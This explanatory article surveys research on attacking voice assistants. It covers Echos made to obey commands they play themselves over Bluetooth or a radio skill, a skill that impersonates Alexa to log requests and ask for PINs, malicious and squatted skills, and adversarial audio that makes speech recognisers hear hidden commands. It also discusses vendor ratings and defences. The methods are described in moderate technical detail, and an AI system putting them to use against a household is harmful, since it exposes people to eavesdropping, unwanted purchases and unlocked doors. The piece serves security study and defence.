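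Amazon was working on the problem before it sold its first Echo. Language Log's *Alexa disguises her name?* describes an Amazon patent from September 2014 on ignoring commands in broadcasts. According to the patent, a command broadcast during a popular sports event could annoy customers and flood Amazon's servers with millions of simultaneous requests. The method uses acoustic fingerprints, which are compact summaries of a recording that are quick for a computer to compare. Before a planned advertisement, Amazon sends its fingerprint to the devices, which then ignore the matching sound, according to Engadget's *Alexa will stay calm during Amazon's Super Bowl ad* (2018). For an unplanned broadcast, such as a joke on a talk show, Amazon's servers look for the same audio arriving from many homes at once, create a fingerprint on the spot and stop further devices from responding. Amazon estimated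 that this keeps 80 to 90 percent of devices silent, according to Fortune (2018).

The method for unplanned broadcasts works only because many homes hear the same thing at the same time. If an attacker plays a command in a single home, the servers have nothing to match it with.

### An Echo that gives itself orders

*Alexa Versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022) showed that an Amazon Echo Dot accepts spoken commands that it plays itself, so an attacker doesn't need a television or separate loudspeaker in the home. The attacker gets the device to play a recording that contains the wake word and a command. The device's microphones, a few centimetres from its loudspeaker, pick up the sound, and the device sends it to Amazon's servers like any other request. Earlier researchers had made Android phones and Windows computers give themselves commands in this way, but those attacks required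 the victim to run malicious software first.

The attack depends on what an Echo does when it detects the wake word while playing audio. It lowers the volume of most audio to hear the user better but keeps playing, so the rest of the attacker's command still comes out. However, it pauses the short clips that skills (Alexa's apps) can insert into their replies, so a command in one of these clips usually cuts itself off.

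That leaves two ways to deliver the recording. In the remote version, the attacker publishes a skill that makes the Echo play an internet radio station. The attacker controls the station, so they can change the broadcast at any time and send commands to many Echos at once. But the victim has to open the skill, and if they close the station, the attacker has to start again. At the time of the research, developers could create radio skills only for the US.

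In the nearby version, the attacker connects a phone or laptop to the Echo by Bluetooth and uses the Echo as a wireless speaker. Pairing required no PIN and took about 25 seconds, and a paired phone could reconnect days later without repeating the process. A guest or repairman could therefore pair a phone while briefly alone with the speaker and attack later from outside. John Bambenek, a security researcher Threatpost interviewed, thought that victims of domestic violence were most at risk. An abusive partner or former partner is much more likely than a burglar to have had a few minutes alone with the speaker.

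### The full volume vulnerability

The Echo lowers its volume after the wake word, which gives it some protection because the recogniser often fails to recognise the end of a long command. Esposito and colleagues found a way around this by accident. During the Bluetooth tests, the Echo sometimes kept playing at full volume after the wake word, and they traced this to an earlier command that should have stopped the playback. The command stops a radio station but not a Bluetooth stream. The Echo apparently treats the stream as finished anyway, so it does not lower the volume at the next wake word.

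This is an ordinary programming mistake in which the software's record of what it is doing becomes wrong. The error lasts until the stream ends and occurs only over Bluetooth.

To measure its effect, the researchers played commands in synthetic voices to a third-generation Echo Dot set to volume 5 out of 10. They tested the device in the open, close to a wall, and surrounded by objects, which reflect more of the sound back to the microphones. They played each command about 12 times in each position and converted its success rate to a score from 0 to 10, rounding up, so 23% became 3 and 97% became 10. The table shows the results for the voice that worked best. Where there are two numbers, the second is the score with the full volume vulnerability.

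| Command | In the open | Near a wall | Among objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the time | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Turn off the light | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Call a named contact | 2 → 10 | 8 → 8 | 8 → 9 |
| Open the attacker's skill | 0 → 8 | 4 → 4 | 6 → 10 |
| Call a phone number | 0 → 6 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 10 |

Short commands hardly needed help, because much of the command had already played by the time the Echo reacted to the wake word. Faster voices worked better for the same reason. Dialling a number never worked at reduced volume. The 99% success rate in the paper's abstract applies only to an Echo placed among objects. In the other positions, the average was above 50%. Placement among objects was also the most common in the researchers' small survey, reported by 10 of 18 Echo owners.

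Some voices stopped working after the researchers used them many times in a row, perhaps because Amazon had a defence against repeated recordings. Changing the pitch slightly or waiting a few minutes made them work again. The researchers confirmed that a fourth-generation Echo Dot also had both weaknesses, but did not measure success rates on it.

With the full volume vulnerability, they also tried complete attacks on their own accounts:

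- They switched off lights in 14 of 15 attempts.
- They called a phone number, which lets an attacker listen to the room, in 11 of 15.
- They bought something on Amazon in all five attempts, though once it was the wrong product.
- They changed an online calendar in eight of nine.

Alexa asked for confirmation before some of these actions, but this offered no protection because the recording could include a "yes" a few seconds later. The paper mentions unlocking a front door as a danger, though the researchers tested only lights, and a lock may require a PIN.

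All of these figures come from the Bluetooth version. The researchers did not measure how well the remote version worked because radio skills were unavailable outside the US. The remote version cannot use the full volume vulnerability, so a remote attacker would probably get results closer to the first number in each cell, which is enough to switch off a light but not to dial a number.

### How the attacker stays in control

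Besides giving the Echo commands, the researchers wrote a skill, Mask Attack, that impersonates Alexa. The attacker opens it with a spoken command, and from then on the user talks to the attacker's program without knowing it.

Normally this would not last long, because Alexa closes a skill if the user does not reply within eight seconds. But a skill can add pauses to what Alexa reads out, and the skill stays open during each pause. Amazon's rules limited silence to ten seconds in total, even across consecutive pauses. In practice, Alexa enforced only the 8,000-character limit on replies, which left room for more than 400 ten-second pauses, or over an hour of silence. Before the hour was up, the attacker could have the Echo play another short command to start another hour of silence.

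Whatever the user says during the silence goes to the skill, including requests to open a different skill. Mask Attack forwards each request to a server, which gets the answer from the real Alexa, and the skill then reads that answer to the user in Alexa's usual voice. The attacker gets a record of the household's requests and can change any reply. The skill could also ask for the PIN that protects the front door, and the user would have little reason for suspicion, since Alexa also asks for PINs.

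Users are also unlikely to stop the attack by accident. Saying "Alexa, stop" closes Mask Attack but not the radio station behind it, so the user has to say it twice. The command has no effect on a Bluetooth stream. Restarting the Echo ends both the radio and Bluetooth versions, but only 27% of the surveyed owners had ever deliberately switched theirs off.

### The trial in three households

To find out whether people would notice the attack, the researchers replaced the Echos in three homes with their own device, in the same place and facing the same way. They told the residents that this was a usability test and explained the attack afterwards. The percentages in the paper suggest that about six people took part.

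In all three homes, the researchers paired a phone with the Echo without anyone noticing. They later reconnected from outside and gave commands from 8 metres away through two walls in two homes, and from 3 metres away through one wall in the third. When they reconnected while residents were near the Echo, it announced the connection. Half of the residents understood that a device had connected, and none considered it an attack. One asked Alexa what had happened, but Alexa's answers did not reveal the Bluetooth connection.

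The commands themselves were much easier to notice. Everyone in the same room heard them, and so did everyone in the next room if the door was open. With the door closed, one person thought somebody was talking outside. Nobody understood them from farther away. This is the attack's main weakness, and an attacker would have to wait until the residents were out or asleep. The researchers also hid commands in songs, but at best 2% of these recordings got the Echo to carry out a complete command.

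Mask Attack did better than the audible commands, capturing all 41 requests the residents made. Everyone noticed that Alexa was slow and sometimes gave wrong answers, but they attributed this to a bug. One person saw the light ring blinking and restarted the device to be safe. The others continued until the researchers ended the test. Several said they often got strange replies from Alexa anyway, so the product's normal unreliability helped hide the attack.

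These results probably make the attack look somewhat harder to detect than it would be in ordinary life. The residents knew that researchers were observing an unfamiliar device, so they had an innocent explanation for anything odd. But they were also paying more attention to the Echo than most people do.

### What Amazon fixed

Esposito and colleagues reported three flaws to Amazon's vulnerability research programme on 21 January 2021: the Echo's acceptance of commands it played itself, the full volume vulnerability and the excessive pauses. Amazon asked for details and discussed the attack and possible remedies with them in a call on 18 February. It rated the report "Medium". In November 2021, all three flaws were still unfixed. Amazon said it was working on fixes for December and did not object to publication.

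The paper became public in February 2022 and attracted press coverage. On 8 March, Threatpost added a statement from Amazon to its article. Amazon said it had fixed a "remote self-wake issue" in skills, caused by long silent pauses, and that it monitored published skills for malicious behaviour and blocked offenders. Amazon did not mention Bluetooth or the full volume vulnerability in the statement.

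Threatpost nevertheless reported that Amazon had patched "the command self-issue vulnerability", which is a much broader claim. This is partly because Amazon's wording was unclear. It described a fix for self-waking "caused by" silence, but in the paper the silences keep a malicious skill open and do not make the Echo wake itself, so it is unclear what the fix covers. The most natural reading is that Amazon began to enforce its ten-second limit. That would make it harder to impersonate Alexa for long, but an Echo playing a stranger's Bluetooth stream could still accept commands from the stream.

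HotHardware's *Hey Alexa Go Hack Yourself* also reported a patch, but added that an attacker close enough to pair with the Echo could still use the attack. In *Can Your Amazon Alexa Devices Be Hacked?*, BGR later wrote that it knew of no widely known, unpatched way to take over current Alexa devices remotely, but it still described Bluetooth pairing followed by recorded commands as a possible attack. Neither article reports a systematic test of the patched software. HotHardware tried similar tricks on Google's speakers and managed only to switch its own lights on and off. Google's speakers may therefore have been more resistant, but the test was informal.

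### Medium or 9.8

The flaw is publicly listed as CVE-2022-25809. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-25809* (2022), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it a severity of 9.8 out of 10, which is critical. Amazon had called the same research "Medium", which corresponds to a score of 4.0 to 6.9 on the CVSS scale.

The 9.8 score comes from the US standards agency NIST, whose National Vulnerability Database adds scores to CVE entries, and not from Amazon or MITRE, which issued the CVE label. NIST's analysts work from public information, and the change history at OpenCVE shows that the score appeared on 9 March 2022, together with a link to the paper. Aqua Security's *CVE-2022-25809* (2022) lists the ratings behind the score. According to NIST, an attacker can easily carry out the attack over a network, without an account or any action by the victim, and the damage to confidentiality,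 integrity and availability is high.

NIST's answers combine the worst features of two versions of the attack, and no single version has both. The remote version works over a network but needs the victim to open a skill, while the Bluetooth version requires nothing from the victim but needs the attacker to be nearby. The table shows the score the CVSS formula produces for each version separately. Only the score in the top row is NIST's.

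| Case | Attacker's position | Victim has to act | Damage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's answers | Network | No | High | 9.8 (critical) |
| Malicious skill | Network | Yes | High | 8.8 (high) |
| Bluetooth | Nearby | No | High | 8.8 (high) |
| Malicious skill, limited damage | Network | Yes | Low | 6.3 (medium) |
| Bluetooth, limited damage | Nearby | No | Low | 6.3 (medium) |

Most of the gap therefore depends on a judgement of how serious the damage is. Amazon did not publish its reasons, but "low" could be argued on the grounds that the attacker cannot read files or take over the account, Amazon sends an email about every purchase, and the customer can cancel it. The case for "high" is that the attacker can record everything the household asks Alexa, may obtain a PIN, and can control any connected device. A score of 9.8 is too high for any household, though "medium" seems too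 low for one with a smart lock.

NIST was also inconsistent. The near-ultrasound attack NUIT has its own entry for Echo Dots, GCVE's *CVE-2023-33248* (2023), which shows that the analysts scored it 7.6 and decided that the attacker has to be nearby and the victim has to do something. Both flaws let a stranger give spoken commands to the same family of speakers, and the Bluetooth attack arguably requires less from the victim.

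The public records are also unclear about the remedy. OpenCVE's *CVE-2022-25809* (2022) lists no solution from the vendor, while Positive Technologies' *PT-2022-17534 · Amazon · Amazon Echo Dot* (2022) advises owners to update to a version that includes a fix. Both statements look like standard text, not the result of a check. The entries at INCIBE and Aqua Security contain no firmware version numbers, so an owner cannot use them to tell whether a particular Echo is safe. Someone who read only the databases might think that a critical flaw had remained open for years, even though the headlines might suggest that Amazon had fixed everything in 2022.

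### Could an Echo ignore itself?

An Echo should be able to stop this attack more easily than one from an outside source, because it has an exact copy of everything it plays. Esposito and colleagues recommend that the device check its outgoing audio for the wake word and ignore its microphones if they pick up the same word at that moment. Amazon's fingerprints rely on the same idea, but this check would be much simpler because the device would only have to compare its own output with its own input. Inventors described ways of detecting self-generated wake words in patents as early as 2013. The researchers suspected that the Echo Dot, which has four microphones, might already contain something similar. They could not confirm this, and any such protection did not work well enough to prevent the attack.

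Such a check is probably difficult because people also talk while the device is playing music. A device that ignored its microphones for too long would miss real requests, and reflections from a wall or shelf make its own sound harder to recognise. Even so, the check could tolerate some errors, because few songs or podcasts contain the wake word followed by a request to unlock a door.

The researchers also suggest distinguishing people from loudspeakers. One method detects low frequencies that loudspeakers produce and human voices do not. Another measures the airflow from a person's mouth, but requires a sensor the Echo Dot lacks. Speaker recognition could reject unfamiliar voices, though it would have to be trained on recordings that an Echo had played to itself. Synthetic voices have also fooled such checks before.

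The Bluetooth version of the attack has a simpler remedy. If Alexa required the owner to approve each new device in the phone app, a visitor could no longer pair a phone in 25 seconds. This would be inconvenient at parties, but 10 of the 18 owners surveyed had never used their Echo as a Bluetooth speaker.

### How malicious skills get into the store

The remote version works only if Amazon accepts a malicious skill and somebody opens it. Neither was especially hard to arrange.

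People open a skill by saying its name, which Alexa can mishear. According to Esposito and colleagues' summary, *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa* (2018), by Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues, sorted these errors into three groups: words that sound the same but are spelled differently, compounds that Alexa splits in two ("outdoors" becomes "out doors"), and confusion between similar sounds. An attacker can give a malicious skill a name that Alexa tends to hear when people ask for a popular one, so a user who pronounces the popular skill's name correctly can still open the malicious one.

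There is little sign that criminals adopted the idea. Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues examined more than 90,000 skills for *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (2021) and found no systematic squatting. But they also found that several skills could have exactly the same name, so an attacker might not need Alexa to mishear anything.

Amazon reviews skills before it publishes them. Cheng, Wilson and colleagues tested this review by submitting skills that deliberately broke the rules, and Amazon certified them (*Dangerous Skills Got Certified*, 2020). Better reviewers would have solved only part of the problem, because a skill's code runs on the developer's server, not on the Echo, and the developer can change it after approval without another review. An attacker can submit a harmless quiz, wait for approval, and then make it malicious.

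In *Smart Spies* (2019), the German security company SRLabs demonstrated such apps on both Alexa and Google Home. One app announced a false security update and asked for the user's password, which it sent to the developer's server. Another pretended to close when the user told it to stop, but kept listening. Checkmarx, a security testing company, had earlier built a similar eavesdropping skill using the feature that makes Alexa listen again when it has not understood a reply. Amazon fixed that problem, according to Digital Trends. Amazon's 2022 statement on *Alexa Versus Alexa* still listed silent requests for another reply among the behaviours it monitored, so skills could presumably still make them.

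Attackers could also get a skill onto a victim's account without any spoken trick. Check Point Research found flaws in Amazon's web services that let an attacker silently install and remove skills and read the owner's voice history if the owner clicked one malicious link. Check Point reported the flaws in June 2020, and Amazon fixed them. Because they were ordinary web bugs, Amazon could fix them on its own servers without changing how Alexa listens or how Amazon reviews skills.

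In June 2023, Google shut down Conversational Actions, its counterpart to Alexa skills, which removed the kind of app that SRLabs had used on Google Home. Amazon kept its skills, and Alexa+ can also call outside services that its language model selects. If the model selects the service, attackers may gain less from a name that sounds like another service's, but whoever approves the services has more responsibility.

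Outsiders still have trouble checking what an approved skill does. *Alexa Is Dynamic Content Safe* (2025) examined skills that fetch material such as news or ticket listings from other servers. Its researchers could not see these connections directly, so they built a chatbot that talked to the skills and looked for clues in the answers, such as recent headlines or the name of a website. They did not track how a skill's answers changed over time, because Alexa's replies varied too much between conversations to compare reliably.

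## EvilHarmony and altered audio that speech-recognition services mishear

Adversarial audio causes a speech recogniser to transcribe words that nobody in the room can hear. In an example on the website for Yuan, Zhang and colleagues' *EvilHarmony* (2025), the researchers altered a recording of two people debating, and Tencent's service transcribed it as "what is the weather".

The researchers reported their method to the affected vendors. Google's abuse programme judged it high-impact and paid them $5,000. Microsoft rated it low severity and passed the report to the product team. Researchers have also disagreed for years about whether such audio threatens anyone outside a laboratory.

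### The problem the attacker solves

Call the original recording x, the alteration d and the text the attacker wants t. The attacker needs a d that makes the recogniser output t for x + d and that a listener hardly notices. Attackers usually write this as a single quantity to make as small as possible:

minimise L(x + d, t) + c × A(d)

L, the recognition loss, measures how far the recogniser is from outputting t. A measures how audible the alteration is, for example by its power. c sets the balance between the two, so a larger c makes the alteration quieter but less likely to work. Some researchers instead set a fixed limit on A and minimise only L.

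The loss depends on the recogniser's design. One common loss is connectionist temporal classification (CTC). For each short frame of sound, a CTC recogniser assigns a probability to every letter and to a blank. It then merges repeated letters and drops the blanks, so several sequences can produce the same text.

Suppose a recording has two frames and the attacker wants the text "a". The sequences "a, a", "a, blank" and "blank, a" all produce it. If each frame gives "a" a probability of 0.1 and the blank 0.9, the three sequences total 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.19. The loss is the negative logarithm of this total, −ln 0.19, or 1.66. If the attacker alters the recording so that the probability of "a" in the first frame rises to 0.6, the total rises to 0.64 and the loss falls to 0.45. A two-second command has about a hundred frames, each with a probability for every letter of the alphabet, but the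 calculation is the same, and the attacker uses gradient descent to find which parts of the recording to change.

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, reported that their white-box attack on DeepSpeech succeeded 100% of the time, whatever the original audio and target text. They supplied the altered audio as files. An attacker who wants to play it through a loudspeaker has to allow for echoes, usually by averaging the loss over many simulated rooms, and this tends to require a louder alteration.

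Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared adversarial audio with the original speech, sound by sound, in *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*. They found that the alterations exploit confusions that recognisers are already prone to, such as vowels that drift towards the neutral "uh" and consonants that resemble each other.

In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any wrong transcript. This is easier than forcing a particular one, because there are far more wrong transcripts than right ones, but the attacker can't use it to give a voice assistant a chosen command, such as switching off a light.

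### Devil's Whisper and the substitute model

The formula is of little direct use against Alexa or Google Assistant, because an attacker without the parameters cannot calculate how L changes. *Devil's Whisper* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) tries to get around this by assuming that an assistant uses the same recogniser as the vendor's online transcription service, or a similar one. Anyone can open an account with such a service and study its results.

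The researchers first sent the service many recordings, collected the transcripts and trained a substitute model to give the same answers. After about 5,100 queries, only 25% of the altered audio that fooled the substitute also fooled Google's service. In earlier research on commercial image recognition, 800 queries were enough for more than 90% of altered images to fool the service as well as the substitute, though the images were only simple pictures of digits. Speech recognisers are harder to copy because they have several stages and must handle a signal that changes over time.

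Their improved method needed about 1,500 queries and had four steps:

1. The researchers generated the commands they wanted with text-to-speech software, varied the recordings and sent them to the service.
2. They trained a small substitute on the transcripts. It knew little about speech in general, but it had learned how the target heard these particular commands.
3. They added a second, much better recogniser, the open-source Kaldi ASpIRE model, which had no connection with the target.
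4. They made adversarial audio with both models and selected the most promising recordings to play to the target.

The two models complement each other because altered audio that fools both is less likely to depend on a quirk of either one, so it is more likely to fool a third model.

At least one recording worked for 98% of the commands tried on Google Assistant, Google Home, Echo and Cortana. The researchers counted a recording as working if the device carried out the command at least twice in up to 30 plays. At the minimum rate of one in 15, an attacker would have to play the song about ten times for an even chance of success. Many recordings may have worked much more often, but the 98% figure does not measure that. The attack also assumed a loudspeaker within about two metres of the device.

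Some recordings also worked on Siri, although Apple offered no public transcription service for the researchers to copy. The researchers contacted the vendors before publication and were still waiting for replies when the paper appeared.

### Searching with nothing but the transcript

A substitute only approximates the target, so other researchers searched for the alteration on the target itself. Earlier attacks of this kind used the confidence score, an estimate of how likely the transcription is to be correct, which rises slightly when an alteration goes in the right direction. But many commercial services return only the text. Most small alterations don't change the text, so the attacker learns almost nothing from them.

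One solution is to start with audio that the service already transcribes as the command, move it gradually towards the harmless carrier, and undo any step that spoils the transcript. The search is enormous because a second of speech typically consists of 16,000 measurements. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng et al., 2021) splits it into smaller problems and solves them together. The paper's attack, Occam, succeeded every time on services from Google, Alibaba, Microsoft, Tencent, iFlytek and Jingdong, with an average SNR of 14.23 dB. At that ratio, the alteration has about one twenty-sixth of the recording's power and a fifth of its amplitude, and listeners can often hear it.

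Occam needs a service that returns a transcript for every query, which smart speakers do not do. For voice assistants, Zheng and colleagues developed a version that sends no queries and relies on transfer, meaning that audio made to fool one model can also fool another. Its success rate averaged 52%.

Later work mostly tried to find such audio with fewer queries. *PhantomSound* (2023) needed about 300 queries to cause any error and about 1,500 to produce a chosen command, which took less than half an hour. The attack worked on five commercial devices when the audio was played aloud. It also got past three liveness checks, which try to tell a living speaker from a loudspeaker, in more than 95% of attempts.

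*ALIF* (2024) describes an attack that changes the command before it becomes sound. Text-to-speech software first converts a sentence into linguistic features, a numerical description of what to pronounce, and then generates audio from them. The attack alters these features until people no longer understand the speech but the recogniser still does. *ALIF* reports that this can take a single query and that the audio survived updates to the recogniser better than older attacks did. That would make sense if the attack depends more on how speech is put together than on the fine detail of one model. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack that uses speech features and a vocoder, a program that turns features back into sound.

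Fang and colleagues' *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) describes an attack that needs no queries to the target system because the audio is optimised against several different recognisers at once. This takes a lot of computing power, and the resulting audio does not sound very good.

### What EvilHarmony added

Yuan was one of the two lead researchers on Devil's Whisper, and several of her colleagues worked on both that project and EvilHarmony. They presented EvilHarmony at a security conference in San Francisco in May 2025. The researchers analysed which features matter in audio that fools commercial recognisers, and used their findings to design an attack whose main aim was stealth.

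The researchers tested English commands on six transcription services and Chinese commands on Aliyun, Alibaba's cloud service. The Chinese commands included "open the door", "navigate home" and "send a message to boss". They also attacked Google Assistant, the voice assistant on a Surface Pro 9 computer, and the voice input of Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. They ran separate listening tests for the English commands, the Chinese commands and the attacks played aloud.

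The website shows selected demonstrations, which are good evidence that the attack can work but poor evidence of how often it does. The Tencent example alters audio of a debate, whereas most earlier attacks hid commands in music. Music masks alterations fairly continuously, but the pauses in a debate make them harder to hide. If listeners still notice little, attackers could use podcasts, interviews and news clips as well as songs.

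The confidence-score field is empty in the Aliyun replies reproduced on the website, so the attacker sees only the text, as in Occam.

The number of successful attacks also depends on how success is defined. For a group of clips labelled "Phantom", which may come from a rival method used for comparison, Aliyun returned "Turn on the light" but also "You open the window" and "To make it a warmer". A person can guess the intended commands, so a researcher might count the last two as successes, but would count them as failures if every word had to match. An assistant built on a language model might also accept the general meaning, since vendors added the model to interpret loosely worded requests.

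### One method, two verdicts

Google described the report as "an abuse-related methodology with high impact", which is a judgement about a technique. An abuse programme deals with ways to misuse a product, even when they involve no programming mistake, so adversarial audio fits it well. Microsoft's Security Response Center instead judged the severity of a flaw in a product. A report that identifies no faulty code or stolen data is at a disadvantage on such a scale.

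The two companies' affected products also differed. Google Assistant runs on phones and speakers, and in many homes it controls lights, heating and locks. The researchers' Microsoft target was the assistant on a Surface portable computer, where a false command can be a nuisance but seldom unlocks a door. Microsoft had withdrawn its Cortana app from Windows in 2023 and no longer had an assistant as widely used in people's homes.

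Transcription services are harder to judge. Someone who submits a doctored recording to their own account deceives only themselves. Harm arises when a company transcribes other people's audio and acts on the text, for instance to take orders by phone or check videos for banned content. Microsoft cannot know how each customer uses the transcripts and may well consider this the customer's responsibility, while the customer may assume the transcripts can be trusted.

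"Impact" and "severity" also differ in meaning. A method can do great damage when it succeeds and still deserve a low severity rating because it rarely succeeds, or because the attacker needs a loudspeaker near the device. Two analysts who agreed on every fact could therefore have written these two replies. Google and Microsoft were also each rating the danger to their own product, whereas Amazon and NIST rated the same product in the case of the self-issued Alexa commands, so at least one of those ratings had to be wrong.

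The researchers' website gives no reasons for either verdict, so all of this is inference. The difference in products probably mattered most. Microsoft's rating is easy to defend for a laptop but harder for a transcription service whose customers cannot inspect the model.

In the replies the researchers quote, neither company promises a fix. Google paid a reward for the discovery. Microsoft rated the report lower but referred it to the product team, which could retrain the recogniser, so its response could in principle have done more to fix the flaw.

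### What a vendor's thanks are worth

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Whispering Under the Eaves*, used adversarial audio to protect people from speech recognition. Their tool, AudioShield, alters a caller's voice so that the person at the other end can understand it but an eavesdropper's speech recogniser transcribes it incorrectly. The attack is untargeted, meaning that any wrong transcript counts as a success.

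There is no time during a live call to calculate a new alteration for each sentence, so AudioShield uses the same one for all speech. The researchers find it in advance by minimising the average loss over a large collection of recordings. AudioShield also adds the alteration in an unusual place, the short code that a program called an autoencoder makes when it compresses speech. The autoencoder then rebuilds the sound from the altered code, so the speech differs slightly throughout instead of having a layer of noise on top.

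EvilHarmony caused wrong transcripts in more than 75% of tests on the services of Google, Amazon, iFlytek and Alibaba, on two recognisers based on language models, and on one conventional recogniser. The rate averaged 87.5% in live calls and was 69% when a loudspeaker played the audio in a room. The results for the two language-model recognisers suggest that a newer design has not removed the weakness.

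All four companies reportedly thanked the researchers, but this is very little evidence of what they did next, since a security team may thank a researcher for a report it has already decided to close. It is also unclear what the companies should have fixed, because the researchers presumably did not want their tool, AudioShield, to stop working. A recogniser that resisted it would help eavesdroppers as well as Google's paying customers, including those who caption videos or transcribe their own meetings.

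Google may have changed something after paying for the EvilHarmony report, but any change did not stop a closely related method that appeared a year later. *Hearing Without Noticing?* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that this method had a 100% success rate through the air on Gemini, Alexa and Doubao, and similar results on five commercial transcription services.

### How practical are these attacks?

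Abdullah and colleagues made the best-known sceptical case in *The Faults in our ASRs* (2021). They reviewed the published attacks, ran their own tests, and found that adversarial audio almost never worked on any model except the one it was made for. If so, most of the research would be useless to an attacker who cannot obtain Alexa's parameters. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) reached a similar result for programs that remove background noise from speech. Attacks with full access to the model worked, but each one worked on only one model and one sentence.

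Attackers who search for working audio by querying the target service directly don't need the audio to transfer from another model. However, Fang and colleagues point out that the queries take a great deal of time and money, and that a vendor can easily detect thousands of nearly identical recordings from one account. The service must also still mishear the audio after it has been played through a loudspeaker in a room and picked up by a microphone.

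The headline figures need to be read with these limits in mind:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Reported success | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | The model's parameters | 100% | Audio supplied as a file |
| Devil's Whisper | About 1,500 queries to a related service | 98% of commands | Two successes in up to 30 plays are enough |
| Occam | Transcripts from the target | 100% | Online services only |
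| Occam without queries | No contact with the target | 52% on average | Played to voice assistants |
| Xu and colleagues | No parameters | 100% | Played to three assistants; the number of trials may be small |

The last row is cautious because of a comparison Xu and colleagues made with older attacks. They give Occam's success rate on the same three assistants as 77.78%, or seven out of nine. The test may have used a larger multiple of nine, but it could have been just three commands on each assistant. A perfect score in nine attempts would still be impressive, but an attack with a true success rate of around 75% would achieve it about once in 13 such tests.

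The transfer problem looks less serious than it did in 2021. The audio that failed to transfer was mostly made against a single model, with the smallest alteration that would fool it, and other models have different thresholds. Attackers can allow for these differences by using several models or making the alteration larger. Devil's Whisper raised the transfer rate from 25% of commands to nearly all of them in this way. Sceptics still have a different objection, because Xu and colleagues accept that robust commercial recognisers force the attacker to make large changes, which often leave the audio noisy or garbled.

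So the question is what people notice. The answers vary wildly:

- In the study for Devil's Whisper, no participant could identify a command after hearing the audio once.
- According to Xu and colleagues, only 10.78% of listeners considered the audio from the query-free version of Occam normal.
- They also report that 46% could identify hidden commands in the audio of an attack called KENKU. Wu, Ma and colleagues, in *KENKU*, had presented it as both efficient and stealthy after tests on eight real systems.

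These studies measured different things. A listener can find a song strange without hearing a command in it, and the attacker mainly needs the command to go unnoticed. Testing only whether participants can transcribe what they hear can also make an attack look stealthier than it is. Lepori and Firestone (2020) studied commands that listeners had reportedly heard as meaningless noise. People who could not write down the words could often still tell such a command from similar noise, complete a familiar phrase it began, or solve a simple sum it contained.

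*Hearing Without Noticing?* addresses the noise directly, starting from the idea that people ignore many sounds they can hear. A program first calculates how much each passage of music would hide from moment to moment and selects the one that best covers the command. Dense electronic music hides a much larger change than soft piano music, which exposes even a small one. The method then changes the penalty A(d). Besides keeping the audio close to the command, the optimisation favours smooth noise that fades into the background over sharp, irregular peaks, which attract attention.

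In a test with 200 participants, 55.6% took EvilHarmony's altered audio for ordinary music, but nearly half noticed something wrong. 10.37% detected speech in it, compared with over 43% for an older method. KENKU also succeeded every time on the three assistants, so EvilHarmony improved only how the audio sounds.

An attacker may need to fool only half the audience. People put up with poor sound in online videos, and most would blame the distortion on a bad recording. A song with a million plays reaches many homes where nobody is paying attention. Targeting a particular household is harder because one suspicious listener can unplug the speaker. The assistant's spoken reply may also reveal the attack, even if the command was well hidden.

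Another reason for caution is that much of the best evidence that commercial assistants are vulnerable comes from one circle of researchers. Kai Chen, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, co-wrote Devil's Whisper, EvilHarmony and *Hearing Without Noticing?*. These researchers know their own methods well and can adjust the volume, distance and carrier until an attack works. Wang and colleagues got weaker results when they tried other people's attacks. That often happens with difficult experiments and doesn't mean that the original figures were wrong, but an ordinary criminal would probably do no better than Wang and colleagues.

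On balance, the sceptics were right about most of the attacks published before 2021, but they are probably wrong about the best ones since. A skilled group can make a commercial recogniser mishear altered audio as a command the group has chosen, including on assistants that now use language models. It is less certain that other attackers would use this method, because playing an ordinary recording of a voice also works when nobody is at home.

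### Cleaning the recording first

The easiest defence is to change the audio slightly before transcribing it. The service can lower the sampling rate and raise it again, round the measurements to coarser values, filter out some frequencies, compress the file or add a little random noise. Normal speech remains recognisable after these changes, but a finely tuned alteration may stop working. The service can also transcribe the recording both before and after the change and compare the results. A large difference, such as "open the door" in the first transcript and song lyrics in the second, suggests that someone has tampered with the recording.

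Such a defence does well against attackers who do not know about it. One who does can include it in the problem. If T stands for the transformation, the attacker minimises

L(T(x + d), t) + c × A(d)

and looks for an alteration that still works afterwards. If T involves random noise, the attacker averages over many random versions. If T includes rounding, which gives gradient descent nothing to follow, the attacker can pretend during the calculation that the rounding did not happen. To beat the comparison of two transcripts, the attacker requires both to say t. Attacks made for loudspeakers have a head start here, because audio that survives a living room will often survive mild compression too.

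An attacker who adapts to a defence does not always succeed. In *WaveGuard* (2021), Hussain and colleagues compared transcripts of audio before and after transforming it, then attacked their own defence with full knowledge of how it worked. The transformations that held up best reduced the audio to a description of what people hear in it and rebuilt the sound from that description. This tends to remove alterations that people cannot hear, so the attacker has to make them more audible, and at some point listeners will notice. The defence should be weaker against attacks such as ALIF or AudioShield, which change the speech itself and add no faint layer that the service could remove.

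AudioShield gives some idea of how well altered audio survives cleaning, although the roles are reversed and the eavesdropper cleans the recording. Jin and colleagues report that their audio withstood countermeasures designed against it better than its competitors did.

*Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* shows that an attacker can also fool a noise-removal program, which is a drawback of using one as T. Larger models were hardly more robust than small ones. Only one model resisted, because its design gave the attacker misleading gradients. Researchers in other fields have repeatedly broken defences of that kind by calculating the gradient in a different way. Adding random noise gave partial protection.

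Vendors can also watch for the repeated queries that attackers use to find audio that works. A customer who uploads 1,500 versions of the same song is probably preparing an attack, and the service could slow down the account or return slightly different transcripts. This would hinder Occam and PhantomSound, but it would do nothing about attacks that send no queries, and little about ALIF if one query is enough.

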